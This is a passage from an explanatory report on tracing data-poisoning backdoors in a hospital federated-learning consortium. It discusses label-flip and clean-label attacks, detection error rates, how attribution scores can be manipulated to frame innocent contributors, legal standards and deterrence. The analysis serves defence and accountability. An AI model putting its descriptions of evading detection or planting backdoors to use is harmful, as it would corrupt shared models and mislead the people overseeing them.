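Someone can also deliberately exploit an honest defect. Reese and colleagues imagine an aerial image classifier that has learned to associate playing fields with schools. An army could build a soccer field on its base so that the model mistakes the base for a school. The deception would be deliberate, but nobody would have poisoned the training data. Likewise, a forged scan with a grey square would show that somebody knew about the model's weakness, but not that a hospital had planted it.

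### Separating an attack from label noise

A model usually learns a backdoor quickly. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that poisoned examples generally have a lower loss than clean ones, with some overlap. Randomly mislabeled examples tend to have a high loss early in training because they contradict what the model is learning from other examples. An arbiter with early checkpoints could therefore check whether the model learned the suspicious scans unusually fast or slowly.

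The difference fades as training continues. *FedRG* (2026) explains that models eventually memorise wrong labels, so their loss falls, while difficult examples with correct labels often keep a high loss. Even at an early checkpoint, loss can only separate a consistent pattern from random noise. An honest defect, such as a scanner stamp that always appears with the same wrong label, would be as easy to learn as a square planted as a backdoor trigger.

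Some attacks leave no trace in the training data except wrong labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied FLIP, an attack that chooses which labels to change and leaves every image untouched, so an arbiter who inspected the training images would find no trigger. Changing 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels planted a backdoor that worked on 99.7% of test images with the trigger.

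Dey and Islam looked for the changed labels by checking whether each image's label matched those of the most similar images. When they measured similarity with the poisoned model, a changed label looked more suspicious than an unchanged one only 54.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Using a separate image model that had never seen the labels raised this to 96.7%. These figures are for an attack that made the model mistake dogs for cats.

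This check finds labels that look wrong, whatever the reason. In an attack that made trucks pass for deer, Dey and Islam's preferred audit deleted 6% of the data, or about 3,000 images. The attack had changed only 1,500 labels, so at least half the deleted images were not part of it.

The type of mistake may be better evidence of intent. In the dog attack, 1,416 of the 1,500 changed labels were on pictures of dogs, and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat". A careless annotator might also confuse dogs with cats, but hardly anyone would label more than a thousand trucks as deer by accident. An attacker who wants an excuse can therefore choose classes that are easy to confuse, such as two diagnoses that doctors often mistake for each other.

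### Separating an attack from unusual data

*Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025) considers it nearly impossible to ensure clean labels at every client in federated learning. A server that sees a high loss at one hospital must therefore work out whether the labels are wrong or the patients are unusual. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, propose adding a measure that does not use the labels. It groups a client's images by the features that the model extracts from them and calculates how far apart the groups are:

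S = log [ Σⱼ nⱼ ‖μ − μⱼ‖² / (C − 1) ]

Here nⱼ is the number of images in group j, μⱼ is the average of their features, μ is the average over all the client's images and C is the number of classes. A high S means the model separates the images clearly. If it separates a hospital's scans clearly but its predictions differ from many of the labels, the labels are probably wrong. If the loss is high and S is low, the scans are probably difficult. The server uses the loss and S to sort clients into those with common, rare or mislabelled data.

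Wu and colleagues tested the method on photographs, brain scans and skin images. They mainly compared the accuracy of the resulting models, not how often the method wrongly flagged a client. In the brain-scan test with 10% of clients mislabelled, the method reached 80.2% accuracy on the harder type of scan, compared with 74.4% for ordinary federated learning. The rare data were ordinary images with added noise, which is simpler than a real difference between patients. Each client calculates its own loss and S, so a dishonest hospital could report false values. FedPCA treats annotation errors and deliberate manipulation alike.

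FLTracer, which looks for changes in a client's behaviour, made more errors when data was spread unevenly across clients. When Zhang and colleagues distributed CIFAR-10 evenly, it caught every malicious client under a BadNets attack and flagged no honest ones. When each client had images of only one class, it caught 94% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 7.67% of honest ones. DnC, an older method, also made no errors on the even data, but it wrongly flagged 27.78% of honest clients on the uneven data. Against an attack that only swapped labels, FLTracer caught 67.5% and 75% of malicious clients in two tests on CIFAR-10, its lowest rates against any attack in Zhang and colleagues' comparisons.

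Some detectors treat any unusual client as malicious. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes one version of SafeFL that tests each client's model on synthetic data and flags the client unless the model's loss is below the median. With ten honest hospitals, this rule would always flag at least five. Other methods also flag honest hospitals that have many scans of the target label.

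### Why clean-label poison leaves little to see

If Hospital 7 adds the square only to benign scans, a second radiologist and a biopsy would both support the labels, so there would be no mislabeled scans, which are the best evidence of a dirty-label attack. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) explains that clean-label poison can also lie close to genuine data in the model's features, which defeats simple label checks and some statistical filters.

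The alteration may be invisible too, since attacks such as Witches' Brew change each image only slightly. For a language model, even harmless-looking number sequences can pass on a trait. The arbiter could still compare the submitted files with the hospital's originals. If 200 files differ from their originals in a way that routine compression or resizing can't explain, somebody or some program changed them. If the hospital altered the originals or kept none, there may be no evidence left.

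A visible square on benign scans might come from one scanner in a screening clinic where nearly everyone is healthy, rather than from an attacker. The arbiter could check by looking for the square on the clinic's few malignant scans, because a scanner would mark those too, but a clean-label attacker would leave them unmarked.

### Negligence

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and it doesn't require intent to harm. If a hospital lets all its staff share one password and an attacker gets in that way, the hospital is a victim of the attack but may still be liable to the other nine hospitals.

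To judge negligence, the arbiter compares what the hospital did with what it should have done, which is usually easier than establishing intent. The consortium can make the comparison easier by agreeing before training on the precautions hospitals must take. It might require each hospital to check a random sample of labels against the original reports, give every employee a separate login and keep hashes of whatever its suppliers deliver.

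A hospital may have done the checks and still produced a bad result. Suppose Hospital 7 supplied 100,000 scans, of which 200 were mislabelled and marked. A random check of 100 scans would have had only an 18% chance of including any of the 200, and the hospital would have had to check about 1,500 for a 95% chance. But anyone who looked at ten of Buckley's available pictures would have had a 98% chance of finding a mislabelled one, so missing that error is much stronger evidence of carelessness.

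If the poisoned examples had correct labels, checking labels would not have revealed them, however large the sample. But a hospital that discovered the squares and told nobody would be at fault even if it had taken every agreed precaution.

### Remedies that do not require intent

The consortium can do a great deal without deciding why the data were bad.

| Remedy | What the consortium needs to establish |
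|---|---|
| Suspending the model | The failure is real and likely to recur |
| Removing data and retraining | The data contribute to the failure |
| Correcting labels | The labels are wrong |
| Payment under a no-fault clause | The contributor's data caused the loss |
| Compensation for negligence | The contributor failed to take due care, and this caused the loss |
| Punishment for sabotage | Somebody acted deliberately |

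The right repair depends on how the data do harm. FedPCA can drop all the data from a mislabelled client, or keep the images on which the model is confident and replace their labels with its predictions. In the brain-scan test, the two options gave nearly the same accuracy, 80.2% and 80.4%. With the grey square, however, the second option could leave the backdoor in place. A model with the backdoor is highly confident that marked malignant scans are benign, so this repair would keep those scans with their false labels.

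Another option is to limit a client's influence without excluding it. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) does this for malicious and unreliable clients by tracking how each client's loss changes between rounds. Its tests used handwritten digits and manipulated losses, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle a medical backdoor. But this approach would let a hospital with rare patients keep contributing while the arbiter investigated.

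Removal may not be enough. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. In three of Dey and Islam's four attacks, about a quarter of the attack's success remained after their audit, and catching more of the changed labels beyond a certain point did not reduce it further. The hospitals should therefore test the repaired model on marked scans before using it again.

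The hospitals could also agree that whoever supplied the harmful data pays for retraining, whether or not the harm was intended. This would settle disputes faster, but hospitals with unusual patients would have reason not to join, because tracing methods are more likely to wrongly flag them. A common fund could instead cover honest errors, with only negligent hospitals paying for their own. A hospital that had bought poisoned scans could then try to recover its payment from the supplier.

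## What a statistical attribution can prove in a dispute

Before the consortium can make Hospital 7 pay for the harm, someone has to show that the hospital's data caused the failure. The main evidence may be a score from UTrace, the gradient method for multi-party computation. An investigator might report that Hospital 7's score exceeded a threshold that an innocent contributor exceeds only once in 1,000 tests. This means the method has a 0.1% chance of accusing a hospital that is innocent. The dispute is about a different probability, the chance that a hospital is innocent given that the method accused it. Concluding from the 0.1% figure that Hospital 7 is 99.9% certain to be guilty confuses the two, a mistake that lawyers and statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy.

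### Ten wrong accusations for each correct one

Suppose that the ten hospitals receive 1,000 error reports, and that poison from one hospital caused exactly one of them. The consortium traces every report with a method that detects 99.8% of guilty contributors, as UTrace did for the easiest attack, and wrongly accuses 0.1% of innocent ones. Each report tests ten hospitals, which makes 10,000 tests, and in 9,999 of them the hospital did not cause the error:

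9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10 wrong accusations

1 × 0.998 ≈ 1 correct accusation

An accusation is therefore right only about 9% of the time. One of the ten wrong accusations would probably be against the guilty hospital, but for an error it had not caused.

The same result follows from the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the method accuses guilty and innocent contributors:

odds of guilt after the accusation = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

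The likelihood ratio is 0.998 / 0.001, or almost 1,000, which is strong evidence by most standards. But before the test, the odds that a particular hospital caused a particular error were about 1 to 10,000. Multiplying those odds by 1,000 gives odds of 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

The result depends heavily on the prior probability of poisoning. The table assumes the investigator initially suspects all ten hospitals equally.

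| Chance that poison caused the error | Chance for each hospital | Chance that an accusation is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% |
| 50% | 5% | 98% |

Nobody knows which row describes a real consortium, because documented poisoning outside the laboratory is rare. An expert can estimate the likelihood ratio from experiments but has no special knowledge of the odds before the test, so it would be more honest to report the ratio and show what it implies for several values of those odds.

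The same problem arises in membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a given record. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) pointed out that false alarms matter most when nearly all the records tested were never in the training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for judging these tests at false positive rates of 0.1% or less, where most earlier ones did poorly. Even 0.1% is far too high for the hospitals, because they have 9,999 innocent cases for each guilty one.

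A consortium could instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for membership inference, as an addition to existing attacks. Nobody appears to have adapted it to contributors. In the example, keeping wrong accusations to 5% of all accusations would require a method that accuses an innocent hospital only about once in 190,000 tests.

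### Evidence that changes the odds

The radiologist's experiments with the grey square strengthened the case more than a better tracing method could. If they raise the probability of poisoning from 0.1% to 50%, the probability that the same UTrace accusation is correct rises from 9% to 98%.

Screening every report before tracing it would help in a similar way. The preliminary check in FLForensics, the method for federated learning, recognised 96% of attack inputs and wrongly passed 2% of ordinary errors, a likelihood ratio of 48. If a consortium could screen its reports that well, and the screening and tracing made independent errors, an accusation would be right about 83% of the time. But the 2% comes from one mistake in 50 tests. If the true rate were 5%, accusations would be right only about 66% of the time.

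A second incident can also help, such as another scan with the same square that is traced to Hospital 7. If the errors are independent, the odds that the hospital is responsible rise from 1:10 to about 100:1, a probability of 99%. But the errors may well be correlated, because whatever made an innocent hospital look guilty the first time, such as an unusual scanner, is probably still there. If a wrongly accused hospital had a 50% chance of being wrongly accused again, the second accusation would only double the odds, raising the probability to 17%. Repeating the training without Hospital 7's scans would be more useful than tracing twenty similar incidents with the same method, because retraining would probably not fail for the same reason.

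A result below the accusation threshold is also evidence, but its strength depends on the attack. For the attack that UTrace detects 99.8% of the time, such a result reduces a hospital's odds of guilt by a factor of about 500. UTrace detected only 35% of lone attackers who used Sleeper Agent, an attack with correct labels. For that attack, the same result would reduce the odds by only about a third, so Hospital 7 could not fairly present it as proof of innocence.

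### What the 0.1% refers to

Rose and colleagues chose UTrace's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary mistakes, but they do not say whether this means 0.1% of contributors or 0.1% of mistakes. The calculation above assumes contributors, the more natural reading because each contributor has its own score. If 0.1% of mistakes led to an accusation against anyone, the 999 ordinary errors would produce only about one wrong accusation, and an accusation would be right about half the time instead of 9% of the time. A judge given only the 0.1% rate could not tell which of these figures applied.

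Rose and colleagues then measured a different rate, the share of innocent contributors that UTrace accused when it traced a real attack. It ranged from 0% to 0.4%. At 0.4%, the 1,000 reports would produce about 40 wrong accusations, and only about 2% of accusations would be right. Neither the threshold nor the measured rates quite fit the example, in which 999 of the reports concern ordinary mistakes by a backdoored model. The threshold came from ordinary mistakes by clean models, and the measured rates came from attacks on poisoned models.

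A method with a measured error rate of zero may still make mistakes. If it makes none in n independent tests, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a mistake. UTrace accused no innocent contributors under Witches' Brew, another attack with correct labels, but the published percentages are consistent with as few as 24 incidents. With nine innocent contributors in each, that would be 216 tests, and the true rate could be as high as 1.4%.

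### Why laboratory rates may not carry over

UTrace's 99.8% detection rate comes from testing one attack, BadNets, on one collection of photographs. Rose and colleagues also tested versions of BadNets on other kinds of data, again with one guilty contributor among ten. The last column applies their results to the 1,000 error reports, with a false positive rate of 0.1% throughout.

| Data | Guilty contributors accused | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an accusation is right |
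|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 99.8% | 998 | 9% |
| Pictures of clothing | 90.6% | 906 | 8% |
| Film reviews | 82.8% | 828 | 8% |
| Malware | 32.8% | 328 | 3% |

Detection also depends on settings such as k, the number of most suspicious examples UTrace uses to score each contributor. With four guilty contributors and a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, raising k from 32 to 64 cut the detection rate from nearly 100% to under 40%. But for an attack on a subgroup of images, four guilty contributors were easiest to detect at k = 256. If an expert tried several values of k after the incident and reported only the one that incriminated Hospital 7, the stated error rate would be meaningless.

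The number of contributors matters as well. With 20 contributors instead of ten, UTrace detected 89% of the guilty ones when two were guilty and 43% when eight were. In all these tests, the researchers knew which attack they had planted, but a real attacker could use one that nobody has studied.

The contributors in the tests had such similar data that an innocent one also had little reason to stand out. A children's hospital among nine general hospitals would stand out because its data are different, even if it had done nothing wrong.

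Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe how a defendant could exploit this kind of weakness. In their scenario, an auditor uses membership inference to persuade a judge or jury that a company trained on sensitive data. The company responds by testing the auditor's method on similar records it never trained on, and the method often flags those too. Hospital 7's expert could do the same by training models on clean scans from similar hospitals and counting how many of those hospitals UTrace flags. If it flagged one in 20, the likelihood ratio would be about 20 instead of 1,000.

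### Whether anyone can measure the rate for Hospital 7

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more fundamental objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Suppose a newspaper wants to prove that a company trained a model on one of its articles, and finds that the model predicts the article's words unusually well. To know how surprising this is, the newspaper would have to know how well the model would predict the article without having been trained on it. That requires retraining the model many times without the article, which the newspaper can't do because it doesn't know what else was in the training data and couldn't afford the computation.

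Testing other articles that the model has never seen does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that half of all models would predict well without having trained on it, while no model would predict any other unseen text well. Tests on the other texts would suggest a false positive rate of zero, but the rate for this text is 50%. Likewise, a threshold that works for nine hospitals could be wrong for the tenth.

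A consortium that has kept a full training record is in a better position than the newspaper, because an auditor can retrain the model without Hospital 7's scans. Zhang and colleagues accept that such retraining gives a sound error rate in the laboratory, where researchers control the data. It could be practical for a small classifier that trains in three to five minutes, since 3,000 runs would take 150 to 250 hours. Under multi-party computation, where one CIFAR-10 training run takes roughly 700 hours, 3,000 runs would take about 240 years.

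The hospitals, however, agree that the model trained on Hospital 7's scans but dispute whether those scans were honest. Leaving the scans out of training shows whether the model needed them to make the error, but not what score an honest Hospital 7 would have received. To find that out, an auditor would need to train models on a version of the hospital's data that independent radiologists had checked, then count how often UTrace flagged the hospital over ordinary mistakes. The consortium could do this for every hospital before the model goes into use, when nobody yet has a reason to argue about the result. Zhang and colleagues' objection therefore applies much less to a false-positive rate that the consortium has measured on its own members than to one borrowed from a published experiment.

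To prove that a model was trained on certain data, Zhang and colleagues recommend methods whose error rate does not depend on retraining. One uses a canary, a meaningless string that the data's owner picks at random from a large set and adds to the data before training. If the owner picks one of 1,000 strings, and the finished model predicts that string better than any of the other 999, the chance of a false positive is at most 1 in 1,000, provided the choice influenced nothing else in the training data. The other two methods are putting a statistical watermark in the text and getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word.

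A hospital could put a canary in its discharge summaries to prove that the operator had used them. This would help if the operator denied using them, but a canary can't show that the hospital's data made the model leave out a penicillin allergy.

### Scores that somebody has manipulated

Error rates measured with honest contributors also may not apply if someone tried to influence the scores. Most research on manipulation concerns contributors who want more credit, because some proposals would pay them according to their attribution scores.

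*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* tested an attack in which one of ten clients added artificial examples to its data that made it look more useful. Before the attack, this client ranked last in all nine combinations of dataset and model. Afterwards, it ranked between second and seventh. The accuracy of the joint model fell by at most 4.4 percentage points and sometimes rose. The shares of most honest clients fell and their order changed, although they had changed nothing themselves. A standard filter for unusual updates was worse at finding the attacker than picking a client at random, and there was no defence designed for this kind of attack.

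An attacker may be able to manipulate the scores without knowing how the consortium calculates them. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) describes contributors who roughly doubled or tripled their share of the credit without this knowledge.

The operator has even more power to distort an attribution. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, trained altered models to change which examples appeared most influential, without changing the training data or miscalculating the influence scores. They moved a randomly chosen example to the top of the ranking in 64% to 88% of attempts, depending on the dataset, while losing at most three percentage points of accuracy. A dishonest operator might use this method to direct suspicion at Hospital 3, and proof that the tracing program ran correctly would not reveal the manipulation. Yadav and colleagues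 point out that detecting it requires access to the training process or its logs, which a replay from a sealed record would provide.

These experiments do not quite show that someone can frame an innocent hospital. Yadav and colleagues used simple linear classifiers and measured influence over a whole set of test images, whereas a forger would have to raise one hospital's score for one error. They also proved that some examples cannot be moved up the ranking under any model. Nobody appears to have shown whether UTrace or FLForensics can resist such framing.

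Some safeguards cover part of the problem. *VeilFL* (2026) proves that an attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of making the system's log attribute a rejected or duplicate submission to an honest client. The proof doesn't cover disputes about poisoned scans that a hospital submits correctly, because those involve no rejected or duplicate submission. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) calculates how much a gradient-based score can change if the data change by a limited amount. If Hospital 7's lowest score within that range were still above every other contributor's highest, an arbiter could at least rule out small differences in the data as the reason it ranked first.

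### The tests in US courts

US federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert's testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave them a flexible list of factors to consider. The table applies these factors to a report that names Hospital 7 based on its UTrace score.

| Daubert factor | The report on Hospital 7 |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Yes, on planted attacks, but not on a real incident |
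| Has it been through peer review and publication? | Several tracing methods have, including FLForensics |
| What is its known or potential error rate? | Known for a few small experiments, unknown for these hospitals |
| Do standards control how experts use it? | No, each expert chooses the settings and the threshold |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | Not yet, and published methods disagree about who is responsible |

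Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence turns this approach into requirements. The expert's testimony must help the court, rest on sufficient facts, and use reliable methods, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. An amendment in December 2023 made explicit that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Reliable application would be the hardest for the investigator to show. UTrace may be reliable for ten similar contributors and the BadNets attack, but the investigator would have to show that it is also reliable for these ten hospitals and this attack.

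A party might try to avoid Rule 702 by submitting the program's ranking without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would prevent this by applying Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence, except for the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and on the usual timetable it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

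Even if the court admitted the report, the other hospitals would still have to persuade it that their claim is more likely true than not, which is the standard in most civil cases. An accusation with a 98% chance of being right would normally meet that standard, while one with a 9% chance falls far short. Meeting it would show only that Hospital 7's data caused the error. A claim of sabotage would also need evidence of intent, and a criminal conviction would require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

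### What an expert would have to disclose

To let a court or the accused hospital check the result, the investigator's report would need to include:

- how many error reports the consortium received, how many it traced, and why it chose this one;
- the program, its version and every setting, with proof of when the investigator fixed them;
- the false positive rate, what it is a percentage of, and how many independent tests support it;
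- the clean data behind the threshold, and how closely those contributors resemble the ten hospitals;
- the scores of all ten hospitals, including those from runs that pointed to somebody else;
- the likelihood ratio, along with the starting odds behind any stated probability of guilt;
- the results of other checks, such as replaying the training without Hospital 7's scans;
- who held the training record, and who could have manipulated the model or the error report.

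Several of these items would reveal information about the other nine hospitals. A court can allow only lawyers and experts to see them, but Hospital 7's expert would still need to see enough to repeat the calculation. If a consortium cannot allow this, the court will probably give its score little weight.

### An injured patient in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient whose tumour the classifier missed could claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. If the patient's claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was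 defective, but the manufacturer can rebut that presumption. A consortium that was liable as the manufacturer could therefore lose on the question of defectiveness by keeping its training record sealed.

The patient doesn't have to identify the hospital that supplied the poison. Attribution would matter later, if the manufacturer tried to recover the money from Hospital 7. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so contracts and national law would govern most disputes between the hospitals. It is also unclear whether training data count as a component of the product. If they do, their supplier could be directly liable to the patient.

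### Arbitration between the hospitals

The hospitals could agree to settle disputes by arbitration, which would also keep patient data out of a public courtroom. The arbiter who opened the sealed record need not be the one who decides the case. Arbitrators usually don't have to apply a court's rules of evidence. The United Nations model law on arbitration, which many countries have adopted, lets them decide which evidence to admit and how much weight to give it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. They could therefore consider a UTrace score that a US judge might exclude.

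This freedom makes the consortium's agreement more important. The agreement could name the tracing method, fix its settings and state how strong the evidence must be for each remedy. For example, a score above the threshold might be enough for the consortium to open a sample of Hospital 7's scans, but not to expel the hospital. The agreement can't remove Hospital 7's right to answer the evidence, because under the model law a court may set aside a decision if a party was unable to present its case.

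No court appears to have decided a case in which one contributor to a joint model accused another on the basis of an attribution score. The closest disputes are copyright lawsuits over whether AI companies trained on particular works. Zhang and colleagues observe that the claimants in those cases typically show that the model can reproduce parts of their work, which is stronger evidence than membership inference. The equivalent for the hospitals would be finding the grey square in Hospital 7's scans.

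## Whether the threat of being traced deters poisoning

If a consortium can penalise a hospital for poisoning a model, other hospitals might be less likely to poison the next one. Shan and colleagues argue that forensics has this effect, writing that "the risk of being caught acts as a strong deterrent". They reason that an attacker facing an ordinary defence can fail many times with little consequence and needs to succeed only once, whereas investigators who can trace attacks need to catch the attacker only once.

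Shan and colleagues argue that the threat of being traced deters poisoning, but they do not test this. Their experiments measured how accurately tracing finds poisoned data, and their simulated attackers faced no penalty for being caught. The argument is also strongest for people who attack repeatedly. If each attack carries a 15% chance of punishment, someone who makes ten attempts has about an 80% chance of being punished at least once. A hospital that wants a backdoor in one model may need only one attempt, and so would face only the 15% chance.

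### When poisoning does not pay

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice that depends on costs and benefits. If offenders care only about their average gain or loss, an offence does not pay when

P × S > G

where G is the gain, S is the sanction and P is the chance of suffering it. For a contributor who poisons a model, P has three parts:

P = chance of discovery × chance of tracing × chance of proof

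Proof here means evidence that satisfies the arbiter or court, and each chance assumes that the previous step succeeded.

Nobody has measured the chances of discovery and proof, so suppose they are 0.3 and 0.5. UTrace, the gradient method for multi-party computation (MPC), identified 99.8% of lone attackers who used BadNets and 35% of those who used the clean-label attack Sleeper Agent. The chances of punishment are then

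0.3 × 0.998 × 0.5 ≈ 0.15

0.3 × 0.35 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

To deter a calculating hospital, the sanction would have to be about 7 times the gain if the hospital used BadNets and about 19 times if it used Sleeper Agent. If Hospital 7 stood to gain $1 million, that would be $6.7 million or $19 million. The consortium should plan for the higher figure, because a hospital deterred from using BadNets by a $7 million sanction could switch to Sleeper Agent.

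| Chance of discovery | Chance of tracing | Chance of proof | Sanction needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.8% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 0.5 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 35% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.5 | 20 |

The last row shows that near-perfect tracing deters hardly anyone if backdoors usually go unnoticed. Doubling the chance that a backdoor is discovered halves the sanction needed to deter poisoning, whatever the tracing method. A hospital network might therefore deter more poisoning by making it easy for radiologists to report odd results than by buying a better tracing program.

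In Becker's formula, a severe sanction can make up for a small chance of punishment, but real offenders seem to respond differently. In a 2013 review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. A contributor also can't pay more than it owns, so a clinic with $5 million in assets has no more to fear from a $19 million fine than from a $5 million one.

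### The cost to honest contributors

A large sanction also frightens honest hospitals, because the arbiter might impose it on the wrong one. Suppose that over the life of the model each honest hospital can expect one wrongful accusation, as in the earlier example of 1,000 error reports, and that 5% of such accusations survive a hearing. With a sanction of $19 million, the expected cost to an honest hospital is

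1 × 0.05 × $19 million = $950,000

With a sanction of $6.7 million, an honest hospital's expected loss is $335,000. If the joint model is worth $500,000 to each hospital, an honest one would join under the smaller sanction but not the larger one. Hospitals with unusual patients would be the first to stay away. A hospital that planned to poison the model would stand to gain an extra $1 million and might still join.

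Wrongful sanctions also don't discourage poisoning if guilty and innocent hospitals are equally likely to receive them. If an honest hospital had a 5% chance of punishment and a poisoner had a 20% chance, only the 15-point difference would deter poisoning.

### Protocols that catch cheating with a known probability

Cryptographers have built deterrence into a definition of security. Protecting MPC against servers that break the protocol is slow, as UTrace's running times show, but assuming that servers will follow it may be too trusting. In 2007, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell proposed a compromise called covert security, which assumes that a party would cheat if it could get away with it, but not if it would probably be caught. A covertly secure protocol has a deterrence factor, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect cheating.

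One of their protocols lets two parties calculate something together without showing each other their inputs. The first party prepares an encrypted version of the calculation for the second party to run. To prevent rigging, the second party asks for ten versions, picks nine at random and makes the first party open them. It then runs the tenth. A single rigged version goes undetected only if it is the one left unopened, so the deterrence factor is 0.9. If every detected cheat led to punishment, a sanction 11% above the gain would be enough to deter cheating.

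This 0.9 comes from the random choice, so unlike UTrace's detection rates, it holds whatever form the cheating takes.

In the original version of covert security, a party that catches another cheating may be unable to convince anyone else, because it could have invented the exchange. Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi solved this in 2012 with publicly verifiable covert security, in which the parties sign their messages. A party that catches a cheat then has a certificate that anyone can check, and nobody can forge one against an honest party. The party being checked must also sign the versions before it learns which ones the other party will open. Otherwise, it could quit whenever it was about to be caught. *Financially Backed Covert Security* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2022) adds deposits that a cheat forfeits once such a certificate exists.

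In the hospitals' case, this would deter a server from tampering with the training but would not deter Hospital 7 from supplying poisoned scans, because doing so breaks no rule of the protocol.

The consortium could, however, borrow the idea of random checks. If 200 of Hospital 7's 100,000 scans were poisoned and the arbiter opened 500 at random before training, the chance of finding at least one poisoned scan would be about 63%. Every hospital would know this risk in advance, which would help deter poisoning, and the check wouldn't depend on anyone noticing a failure later. But it would catch only poison that a radiologist would recognise, which rules out many clean-label attacks. Checking all ten hospitals this way would also expose 5,000 scans, nearly all of them unpoisoned.

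### When better tracing weakens deterrence

Becker's condition treats each contributor separately, but suspicion of one affects the others. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this mathematically, inspired by cyberwarfare. Several potential attackers face one defender, who sees imperfect evidence of who attacked and decides whether to retaliate. The defender benefits from punishing the guilty party and loses from punishing an innocent one.

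Suppose the evidence about a backdoor fits Hospitals 7 and 8 equally well. If the arbiter thought both were equally likely to attack, each would have a 50% chance of being guilty. If Hospital 7 had a bad record that made it four times as likely to attack, the chances would be 80% and 20%. Hospital 8 could then poison the model with less fear of punishment, because the arbiter would probably blame Hospital 7. Baliga and colleagues show that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, this effect makes all the others more aggressive too.

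They see the same logic in real cyberattacks. According to US officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses, when North Korea was already notorious for hacking. When the model is extended to let one attacker imitate another, attackers are most likely to imitate those who are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. A hospital that wanted to shift the blame might therefore copy the marks of another hospital's scanner, particularly if the other hospital had caused trouble before.

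In Baliga and colleagues' model, a defender may see an attack where there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks if the attackers are no harder to identify than before. Deterrence also improves if the defender misses attacks that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. This favours a cautious threshold like that of UTrace, which usually flags nobody when it fails.

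Other improvements can backfire. One is detecting more attacks whose authors are hard to identify. Suppose that the arbiter punishes a hospital only if it is at least 75% likely to be guilty, and that Hospitals 7 and 8 are equally likely to attack. Evidence pointing to Hospital 7 appears in 80% of its own attacks and in 10% of Hospital 8's, so when it appears, Hospital 7 is guilty with a probability of

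0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%

A new monitoring tool then uncovers attacks by Hospital 8 that used to go unnoticed, but the evidence in those cases also points to Hospital 7. If such evidence now appears in 40% of Hospital 8's attacks, the probability falls to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%

The arbiter no longer punishes Hospital 7, even when it is guilty. The consortium detects more attacks than before but deters fewer.

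Seeking too much certainty can also weaken deterrence. Suppose 80 of 100 accusations are correct. Each is 80% likely to be right, so the arbiter punishes all 100 hospitals. A second test then divides the accusations into two groups of 50, with 48 correct in the stronger group and 32 in the weaker one. The arbiter now punishes only the hospitals in the stronger group, because the weaker accusations are only 64% likely to be right. The number of innocent hospitals punished falls from 20 to two, which is much fairer, but the number of guilty ones punished falls from 80 to 48, so a hospital considering an attack has less to fear.

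Baliga and colleagues find that defenders deter more attacks if they can commit to a policy in advance. The consortium could do this in its contract, for example by promising a fixed sanction for any accusation above a stated score. After very ambiguous evidence, though, the best policy may be to punish less than it would without the commitment.

Deterrence also depends on which sanctions are available. In the model, adding a sanction harsher than every existing one always helps the defender, but adding a milder one can weaken deterrence. If the arbiter could suspend a hospital for a month, it might do so in cases where it would otherwise have expelled the hospital. Matching the remedy to the strength of the evidence is fairer to the accused, but it could weaken deterrence in this way.

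These results are mathematical, and Baliga and colleagues illustrate them with incidents between states. They apply to a consortium only if its members calculate their risks, and its arbiter weighs the evidence, in a similar way.

### Honesty among competitors

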